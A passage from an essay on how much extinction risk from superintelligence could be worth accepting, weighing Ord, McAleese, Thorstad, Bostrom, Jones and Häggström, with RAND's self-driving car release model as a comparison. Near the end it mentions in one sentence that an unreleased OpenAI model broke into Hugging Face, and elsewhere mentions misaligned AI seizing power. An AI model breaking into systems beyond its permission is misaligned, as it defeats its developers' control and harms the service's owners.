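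The tournament also shows why both sides of the comparison must use the same kind of catastrophe. Bernard (2023) notes in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, that both groups thought AI ten to a hundred times less likely to cause extinction than to cause a lesser catastrophe. Taking p from forecasts of catastrophe and s from forecasts of extinction could therefore make AI look a hundred times worse than it should.

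### State risks and transition risks

Only a small part of Ord's 8.7% comes from existing dangers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) separates state risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, from the transition risks that new technologies would bring. State risks total about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year.

McAleese compares this with how much another year of work might reduce the risk from AI, which he guesses is one percentage point. He supposes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that about 50 years of research would bring the risk close to zero. He calls these estimates very uncertain, and they rest on little except judgement. But one point a year is about 300 times the yearly state risk, so his guess could be far too optimistic and an extra year of research would still remove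 more risk than it added. He concludes that if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much state risk building up. At his yearly rate, the total would be about 3%.

The weakest assumption here is that the rate stays constant. Ord says he didn't put nuclear risk higher partly because nobody knows of a way for a war with today's arsenals to cause extinction, and he now expects the arsenals to grow. Still, state risk would have to rise more than thirtyfold before ending it for a century could justify a 10% transition risk. On these estimates, the threat of nuclear war does almost nothing to justify accepting the risk from AI, though it is often the first thing people mention when they argue that the world is already dangerous.

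Transition risks from other technologies are much larger. McAleese combines the risks from engineered pandemics and from unforeseen and other human-made dangers and gets about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He considers this the strongest argument for hurrying to build superintelligence. Humanity's chance of survival is about 83% (0.92 × 0.9) if superintelligence comes last, because humanity has to survive the other technologies and then AI. The chance rises to 90% if superintelligence comes first and protects against the other dangers, since only the risk from AI remains.

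But hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe. In this example, the advantage of going first disappears if hurrying raises the transition risk from 10% to about 17%. McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point, so giving up seven years of research would be enough to cancel the advantage. He doesn't claim to know which effect is larger, and expects the answer to change as the easy safety research gets done.

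### The protection depends on AI going well

In the formula, the protection comes after the transition. If AI causes a catastrophe, it doesn't matter that it could have prevented a later pandemic. An argument that superintelligence would be very good at stopping wars therefore supports a higher e but doesn't change p, and e counts only in futures where the system does what people want.

Even then, e may be well below 1. McAleese thinks full protection follows almost from the definitions, because an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues what people want, isn't itself a danger, and a superintelligent one would be powerful enough to remove all other dangers. But a safe and clever system can still fail to stop a war, because governments may ignore it.

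Bernard breaks the assumption into five premises. The AI must be able to deal with every other existential risk, including those that depend on politics. It must stop anyone else from building a misaligned AI later. It must stay aligned indefinitely, and no malicious person or group may ever gain control of it. Finally, it must foresee every unknown danger. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. That is probably too pessimistic, since an AI capable enough to satisfy one premise is more likely to satisfy the rest, and an AI that fails on one may still remove some of the risk.

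When e is uncertain, we can use its average, because the chance of survival depends linearly on e. For example, if an AI that goes well has a 40% chance of ending all other dangers and a 60% chance of having no effect on them, the average e is 0.4. If s is 8%, the break-even is then about 3.4%.

The premise about later AIs also affects p. The transition is a one-time risk only if the first superintelligence makes later ones safe. If it doesn't, every developer that builds one adds to p, and the total can exceed the break-even point even if each system's risk is well below it.

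### When AI makes the other dangers worse first

AI might also increase the other dangers, in which case e is negative. Suppose s is 8% and AI raises it to 10%, so that e is −0.25. Humanity's chance of surviving the century then falls from 92% to 90% even if the transition is perfectly safe, so no value of p breaks even.

AI will more likely raise the other dangers for a while and lower them later. Ord shares Amodei's worry that language models will help untrained people engineer pathogens, and Bernard mentions that AI could speed up arms races. These dangers come from systems well short of superintelligence, so the dangers arrive before the protection.

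Suppose that 2 of the 8 percentage points fall in the years before superintelligence and 6 in the years after. If weaker AI doubles the early risk to 4 points and superintelligence then removes all the later risk, 4 points remain and e is 0.5. If weaker AI multiplies the early risk by five, 10 points remain and e is −0.25, even though superintelligence still removes all the later risk. Anyone who argues from what superintelligence could one day do therefore also has to account for the risk before it arrives. Safeguards on today's models raise e, even if they only keep the early risk from growing.

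### Would one technology end the danger?

The estimates so far cover one century, and the acceptable risk rises over longer periods. Suppose the other dangers stay at 8% in every century, and AI permanently halves them. The largest acceptable transition risk is then 4.2% for someone who looks one century ahead, 19% for five centuries and 35% for ten. If AI ended the other dangers altogether, the ten-century figure would be 57%. Accepting a large transition risk can look reasonable on this view, but only if AI keeps risk low over centuries when it would otherwise have stayed high.

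Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the dangerous period after a civilisation invents powerful technology, and thought that those who survive it might be fairly safe afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines whether we should expect such a drop in risk, though he is mainly interested in whether reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. He finds that if risk is high now, reducing it has such value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries, compared with almost a thousand at 0.1%.

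He doubts that the optimistic version is justified. People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. This applies especially to AI. If AI produces a century of scientific progress in a decade, as Amodei hopes, it may bring that century's weapons sooner as well as its medicines. To remove most of s, AI would then have to control dangers that otherwise wouldn't have existed for generations.

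Thorstad also disputes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that societies should spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk falls towards zero, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. The same argument could easily be applied to the wealth that AI would produce. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, while the dangers people fear most, such as engineered pathogens, come from technology. Thorstad adds that new safety technology can be dangerous too, and that Aschenbrenner assumes societies spend the right amount, although each country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

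Helping people settle other planets also wouldn't offset much of the risk that AI adds. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, he argues that settlement does little to protect against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

None of this refutes the claim that AI could end the time of perils, and Thorstad doesn't say it does. In a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI puts civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, because the questions it raises are too difficult to settle within the paper. That possibility matters most here, but the design that pushes e closest to 1 may also increase p, which the formula doesn't show. An entity strong enough to prevent every war and every secret laboratory would also be strong enough to impose a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bernard asks what freedoms people might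 have to give up for this kind of security.

One reader of Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that the surprising claim is that risk is high now, since humanity has survived for a very long time. Once someone accepts that claim, the reader argued, a later fall in risk is no stranger than centuries of continued high risk. Another reader replied that steady upward trends, rare sudden changes and slow oscillations would all tend to keep the risk high, and the first admitted to having overlooked oscillations. The second reader also said that neither of them could get far without looking at particular technologies, and I think that's right.

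Carl Shulman discusses particular technologies, which is a good answer to Thorstad's complaint that optimists give few details. In a passage quoted in *Duration of the time of perils*, he expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries because wealth will protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation will stop biological attacks, and local production will make economies easier to restart.

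But it is an awkward argument for taking a large risk with AI, because the other dangers will fall anyway if better detectors and sterilisers can arrive without superintelligence. Suppose that, even without superintelligence, those dangers carry a risk of 8% in the first century and 0.3% in each century after that. Over ten centuries, an AI that ended them all would then be worth a transition risk of only about 10%, compared with 57% if they had stayed at 8% per century. So the case for taking a large risk depends on AI being able to remove dangers that very little else can. Shulman also expects aligned AI to help, and the original argument is stronger if most of the other improvements depend on it.

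### What guesses can support

Dropping Waymo's most disputable correction changed the size of the estimated benefit from self-driving cars, but the estimate still showed a benefit. For AI, a reasonable change to the inputs can reverse the conclusion about whether its protection offsets the risk it adds.

Ord writes that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower," so p could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. If s is 8.7%, AI would need to remove only about 36% of the other dangers to break even at the lower end, while at the upper end even removing all of them would not be enough. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, suspects that even this range is too narrow. He also can't tell what Ord's 10% covers. It might refer only to an AI that seizes power, or it might include a dictator's use of an obedient AI, or AI that makes nuclear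 war more likely. Until that is clear, the comparison may count some dangers twice and leave others out.

More data won't fix this soon. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but the result would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that the forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful.

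The formula can't tell a government whether the risk is 2% or 10%, but it can still help identify bad arguments. Someone who puts AI risk at 10% and all other risks at 5% can't defend building AI as the safer choice for this century, however much protection it promises. Someone who defends it by citing only nuclear war and asteroids has to believe that the transition risk is well under 1%, or that the risk from those dangers is far greater than Ord thinks.

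When the risks are small, the break-even is close to s times e, so only the ratio of p to s matters. If people exaggerate every existential risk tenfold, the verdict hardly changes, but it does change if they exaggerate AI more than the rest. There is reason to suspect that they do. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) describes the "optimizer's curse", in which the item at the top of a ranking tends to be there partly because somebody overestimated it. In his simulation, the top threat's probability is typically more than 50,000 times too high, though he warns that the true factor could be larger or smaller by orders of magnitude and that the article isn't rigorous science.

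AI is the largest risk on Ord's list, so this correction would lower p more than s and make the bargain look better. But engineered pandemics are second and make up more than a third of s, so a defender of AI who used the curse to dismiss the danger from AI would also have to apply it to the danger AI is supposed to prevent.

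## Do lives saved from disease and ageing belong in the same sum?

The break-even transition risk included only existential catastrophes, so a cure for cancer did not raise it. If we measure the risks and benefits of AI by the expected lifespan of people now alive, a cure for cancer counts, and the tolerable risk from AI rises from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

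Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery because he thinks the usual comparison, Russian roulette, is misleading. His patient has advanced heart disease and can expect to live a few more months. A bypass operation might kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. On this view, everyone alive is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure the diseases and reverse ageing.

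Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises expected lifespan when

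(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

With any other figure in place of 1,400, the cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of the old lifespan to the new one. If AI added only 20 years, for 60 in all, it would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If AI added no years, it would be zero. (Better years count too. If life after the launch were twice as good, the cut-off would be 67% with 60 years and 50% with no extra years at all.)

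### The medicine does nearly all the work

Counting a superintelligence's protection against other catastrophes would hardly change the 97%. Ord's estimates of existential risk from everything except AI come to about 8.7% a century, or 0.09% a year. With 40 years of remaining life, the risk of death from ordinary causes is 2.5% a year. If every existential catastrophe killed everyone and the yearly risk stayed constant, adding it to the ordinary death rate would shorten the 40 years to about 38.6.

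If AI ended all those other existential risks but cured no diseases, expected lifespan would return to 40 years and the cut-off would be about 3.5%. If AI cured disease and ageing but left every other existential risk in place, expected lifespan would be about 616 years and the cut-off would be about 94%. The 97% therefore comes almost entirely from medical gains, which the calculation assumes no other research would deliver. Quoting it as evidence that AI would protect humanity from its other dangers misreads the calculation.

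The cut-off also depends on how much people value years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the middle value Bostrom uses, the cut-off falls from 97% to 44%.

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot, so he also tries making each extra year worth less than the one before, using a curve from health economics. 1,400 years are then worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the cut-off without discounting is still 93%. But the curve implies that people would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the years they have left. Hardly anyone would, so it probably understates how cautious people are.

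### What extra wealth is worth

Economists had already studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit was wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) starts with an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of everyone dying is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gained, so running the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and they should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption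 from the start, and they should never switch the AI on.

How soon people should stop running Jones's AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, and people should run the AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer and would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

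The difference is so large because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and Jones's other figures, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is now for the average American, which is too small a gain to justify much risk.

In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction but may also improve medicine. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite immediately, with and without the death rate being halved.

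| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive, and the value of extra years isn't capped as the value of consumption is. On his assumptions, halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk for someone who had no use for extra wealth. So he and Bostrom agree that lower mortality drives the result. Their numbers differ mainly because Jones assumes that medicine doubles life expectancy, from 100 years to 200, while Bostrom multiplies remaining life by 35.

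### People who don't exist yet

The 97% figure depends on the person-affecting view in ethics, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, but preventing future generations from existing doesn't make it worse. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* had already found that people who value only their own survival should take greater risks with AI than humanity as a whole should.

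The future can be added to the sum. Let F be the value of humanity's continued existence, measured in years of life for each person now alive. A failed launch loses F as well, so if humanity would otherwise survive, launching is better only when

x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

When F is zero, the cut-off is 97%, as before. It falls to 49% if the whole future of humanity is worth as much to us as our own 1,400 years, and to 12% if it is worth 10,000 years to each of us. In earlier work, Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, or 1.25 million for each person alive today. Counting 70 years for each future person lowers the cut-off to about 1 in 64,000. The medical benefit to people alive today then hardly matters, and only protection from other existential risks could justify a larger gamble.

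Jones's results suggest that concern for the future does not always favour caution. When he lowers the discount rate so that later generations count for more, the tolerable extinction risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2% (with γ at 2, and assuming AI brings infinite consumption and halves mortality), because those generations would live longer too. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, he finds that a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction. This reasoning holds if AI is the only way anyone will ever get those extra years. If ordinary research would double lifespans a century later, waiting would deprive only the generations in between of the extra years, whereas extinction would prevent all later generations from living at all.

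The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. He complains that Bostrom can argue for speed and then, when challenged, say he was only working out where one perspective leads. Bostrom told readers in an online discussion that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it might be part of a better view and so worth working out separately. He added that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that giving future people less weight is very different from not minding extinction, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. The critic is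 right about this, since a government doesn't need to care about people a million years from now to think it would be terrible for humanity to end with us.

Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The reader imagined a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. The simple model treats this as equivalent to a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first scenario monstrous, but it is the better option for anyone who cares about the future at all, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

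Bostrom answered that the model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, and that it was never meant to show such a risk is "acceptable". The model leaves out who gains and who loses, as well as the falling value of extra years, which is why he built more complicated ones. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are identical. This fairly corrects anyone who reads the 97% as a recommendation. But the reader pointed out that his own example works at any percentage, so anyone who relies on a more careful model to justify a 20% risk still has to explain why a 20% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a fifth of humanity.

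### Consent to a risk for everyone

A heart patient can refuse an operation, and a taxi passenger can refuse a dangerous shortcut if the driver asks first. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing you and your family. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked for consent from hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström believes the company's models may put at risk.

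Medicine's rule of informed consent is hard to apply to a whole society. Häggström cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which nobody can carry out a project that affects many people if everyone has a veto. Without a universal veto, some people bear a risk they can't opt out of, and Hansson thinks we shouldn't call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his response to Bostrom, he wants the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

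When a reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the odds. Who should decide about AI is a separate question from how each choice would affect people, and he expects the processes that settle that question to fall short of full legitimacy. His reply answers the charge that his calculation is improper, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result.

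A majority vote wouldn't please everybody either. If most people voted to wait, a dying woman who wanted to take the gamble would lose her only chance, much as a vote to launch would override a healthy man who wanted to wait. The two decisions aren't quite equal, though, because people can hold another vote after deciding to wait but not after extinction.

People consenting to the risk would also have to specify how many times they accept it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for AI's benefits. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström points out that if developers treated 2% as the limit for each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after a few dozen releases. If the risk were exactly 2% each time, the cumulative probability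 would pass 50% at the 35th release.

### Young and old, rich and poor

The average of 40 remaining years hides a disagreement between the old and the young about how much risk to take, which grows as the medical gain shrinks. If AI offers everyone 1,400 years, someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 96%, and someone with 5 years left a risk of up to 99.6%. If AI adds only 20 years to each life, those limits fall to 25% and 80%.

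Bostrom accepts that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. He thinks this favours speed if society gives extra weight to the worst off. One objection is that people who have reached seventy have had a full life, so the young, who have more to lose, should come first. He answers that old age seems to have little left to offer mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which the imagined medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Most of them valued their remaining time even in poor health, so it would be wrong to assume they had lived long enough.

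Jones likewise finds that poor people have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption benefits them more. But both arguments assume that poor people would share the gains. If only a tenth of humanity got the treatment and everyone else still had 40 years, the average lifespan after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the cut-off based on that average would be 77%. The cut-off for the nine-tenths who got nothing would be zero, so applying the average to everyone would mean that they accept a large risk of death for someone else's benefit.

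### Caring about more than one's own years

Bostrom allows for the fact that people also care about their families. A grandmother might want to delay an AI launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want to hurry it for hers, so he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. Häggström objects that this counts only people alive today, while he also cares about future generations. He imagines asking an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects that they would not name even 1% and would find the question absurd.

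He offers no survey to support this, and the evidence in the online discussion was mixed. One participant cited research in which people didn't judge human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. The same participant noted that birth rates are falling and that few voters make sacrifices for the distant future. But people can care little about distant descendants and still refuse to bet their children's lives on a medical breakthrough. Others wrote that ordinary people want the world to continue and to remain a place they understand. A count of healthy years includes neither preference. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and said that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had not done.

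Death is also the worst outcome in these models. Several readers pointed out that an AI that obeyed a cruel ruler could make survival worse than death, and a long life under that ruler would then count against launching. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would count in favour of launching. Neither 97% nor 33% is a usable limit on the risk without an estimate of how likely each of these possibilities is.

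### Deaths on the road

The calculation for self-driving cars avoids most of these disputes because it weighs deaths against deaths of the same kind. Robotaxis cause some crashes and prevent others. The people they kill are not always the people they save, as with the imagined fleet whose only victims were children near school buses, but each death on either side is the loss of one person and does not threaten humanity's survival.

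For AI, the two sides of the sum differ in kind as well as in number, so judging it requires deciding whether a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as a tenth of the population dying. That question doesn't arise for cars. Jones's model treats the two as equivalent because each person's chance of dying is the same, but he admits that many people would see them differently and want to be more cautious.

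Cars also raise fewer problems of consent. If robotaxis replace worse drivers, a pedestrian who never agreed to them is still safer immediately. A healthy 20-year-old who never agreed to superintelligence would be in more danger at launch, and would benefit only later, if it went well. A launch with a 10% risk of killing everyone would expose her to as much danger in one day as about 150 years of ordinary life at a death rate of 0.07% a year.

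## Does waiting cost more lives than it saves?

If a technology would save lives, people die while everyone waits for it to become safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) quotes Mark Rosekind, a former head of NHTSA, who raised this concern about self-driving cars in 2016. More than 35,000 people had died on American roads the year before, and he asked how many more might die if the country waited for a perfect car. Bostrom asks a similar question about superintelligence.

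### Releasing cars that are only slightly better

RAND researchers Kalra and Groves built a model to answer Rosekind's question, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017). The user enters guesses about the future, including how fast people adopt self-driving cars, how much extra driving the cars cause, how safe they are at first and later, and how much safer ordinary cars become in the meantime. The model uses these guesses to calculate how many people would die each year with and without self-driving cars.

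Ignoring extra driving, the core of such a calculation is

lives saved in a year = D × a × i

where D is the number of road deaths without self-driving cars, a is the share of miles they drive, and i is how much safer they are than human drivers. Take D as 37,000, roughly the American total for 2016. Cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles save 185 people a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save about 26,600. Early release therefore saves few people at first, and its value depends on whether it brings the second situation closer.

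RAND describes two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before any go on sale in the late scenario. Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers adopt the better cars faster.

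Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios to compare releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), says early release would save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the full report, which found that early release saved more lives in the short term under "nearly all conditions". In the long term, early release saved more lives under every combination the researchers tried, often over half a million more.

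This result depends on three assumptions. First, the cars are safer than human drivers when they go on sale, so releasing them early rarely causes extra deaths. Second, people take decades to adopt them, so a late start means fewer of them on the road for a long time. Third, the cars improve faster once many people use them, because their software learns from driving experience.

The last assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2017. According to the abstract of the full report, *The Enemy of Good*, waiting could at best save as many lives as it lost, and only under the implausible condition that the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment. Waymo's cars have since reached about 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark after 271 million driverless miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Those miles were on selected city streets, and driving them took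 a small deployment. But the cars evidently got much better without widespread deployment, so the number of lives lost by waiting may be nearer the low end of RAND's range.

The model also takes for granted that a bad crash stays a bad crash, after which engineers fix the fault and the programme continues. Kalra doubted this herself. She told RAND that a backlash against a single crash could bring the industry to a halt and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right moment for release was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, when the report came out. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced it.)

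### Who bears the risk in the meantime

Koopman and Widen object to a bolder version of the argument, in which the public accepts more deaths now so that the technology matures sooner. Today's road users would then bear a risk to benefit future ones, and that benefit may never come if the technology disappoints. Anyone who defends the trade also has to decide how much to discount lives saved decades from now.

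RAND's 10% rule doesn't require that sacrifice, at least on average. But nobody can confirm a 10% reduction in deaths before release. Distinguishing it from chance would take nearly 400 deaths, or about 30 billion miles of driving, which is more than a hundred times Waymo's total. A company that believes its cars are 10% safer could easily be selling cars that are 10% more dangerous, and the evidence would come from crashes involving the people on the road that year. Companies can get an answer much sooner from injury crashes, which is a good reason to start with small fleets. There is also reason to require more than a 10% improvement, since a large margin leaves room for error in the estimate.

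### Binder's rule

For superintelligence, the simplest model of timing has only two ingredients. Bostrom credits it to Binder (2021). Humanity faces a constant background hazard, written h, which is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys it. The probability that a launch would go well, written q, rises as safety research progresses. If humanity waits t years and then launches, it comes through with probability

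e^(−ht) × q(t)

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. The best date comes when the two effects cancel, which is when q grows by the same percentage each year as the hazard takes away:

q′/q = h

The percentage refers to the chance of success. If a year of research cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 9%, the chance of success goes from 90% to 91%, a relative rise of 1.1%. Ord's risk estimates for everything except AI imply a hazard of about 0.09% a year, so the year of waiting is easily worth it. If a later year of research cuts the chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.45%, the chance of success rises by only 0.05%, which is less than the hazard, and humanity should already have launched.

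If the chance of failure shrinks at a steady rate r, the rule gives a threshold. Humanity should wait until the risk has fallen to

h / (h + r)

and then go ahead. The threshold is also the largest risk worth taking under the model's assumptions.

Bostrom uses the same reasoning for people alive today, so the hazard becomes each person's own chance of dying. He keeps the death rates from his launch-or-never calculation, a constant 2.5% a year before launch and about 0.07% after a successful one. His threshold is

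(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after it.

A constant annual death rate of 2.5% overstates how many people die during a short delay. Deaths are concentrated in old age, and only about 0.75% of the people alive today will die in the next year. In Bostrom's model, everyone who lives to see a successful launch gains the same 1,400 years, so the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it. The table shows how much the difference in death rates matters if the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year.

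| Hazard used | Yearly rate | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks other than AI, from Ord's estimates | 0.09% | 0.9% | 30 years |
| Deaths at today's actual rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Deaths at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |

(The first two rows apply the formulas to the rates shown, and the third matches Bostrom's own result. The 11 years would be slightly shorter in practice, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age.)

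Someone who shares Bostrom's moral premise and all his other assumptions should therefore wait about a decade instead of eight months. His main lesson still holds, because even after the correction, a person who counts only existing people should accept several times as much risk as someone who counts only humanity's survival.

### Discounting, caution and the speed of safety work

Bostrom tries several changes to the basic model. All of these waits assume that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and they keep his 2.5% death rate:

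| Assumptions | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life after launch twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with aversion to risk | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, while the danger comes at launch. A better life after launch shortens the wait, and risk aversion lengthens it slightly. Even in the last row, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 18% to 21%.

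The best wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and wait 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. Slow progress makes waiting pointless because people die in the meantime and the launch is hardly any safer, while fast progress removes most of the risk early.

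This recommendation is uncomfortable because it makes slow progress in safety work a reason to accept an even chance of extinction. It follows from counting only people who would otherwise die within decades. It also treats the rate of progress as fixed, when slow progress might instead be a reason to spend more on safety research or try a different approach.

### A short pause at the end

The most useful of Bostrom's extensions drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the work. He therefore expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

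In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% a year for five. A starting risk of 20% falls to about 14% in under four months and to 10.5% after another year. The following year lowers it by only half a percentage point. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops from 25% to 5% a year. If the starting risk is 5%, the best pause is under four months.

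If people could also choose how quickly to reach that point, the best strategy in the model would often be to hurry there and pause afterwards, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also adds imperfect safety tests. In this version, the starting risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 10% chance of killing everyone passes nine times out of ten. People can launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. In both, the tests help only if someone is willing to cancel a launch because of them.

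The advice to hurry depends on assumed rates of progress. If the burst of progress after the system exists were small, racing to build it would give up years of earlier research for little benefit. In the model, the system is also harmless until launch. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased at the time, so a developer can't assume that an unreleased system is safe. If studying a superintelligence could itself lead to losing control of it, part of the transition risk would arise during the pause.

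### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Another argument against delay is that slowing technology as a whole could prolong a dangerous stage of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity has to pass through a 50-year stage with a risk of 0.1% a year, or about 5% in total. If technology advanced twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the total risk would be about 2.5%. The yearly risk might rise sooner, which would alarm people at the time, but humanity would be exposed to it for fewer years.

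Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because if the risk stays constant, a catastrophe is almost certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

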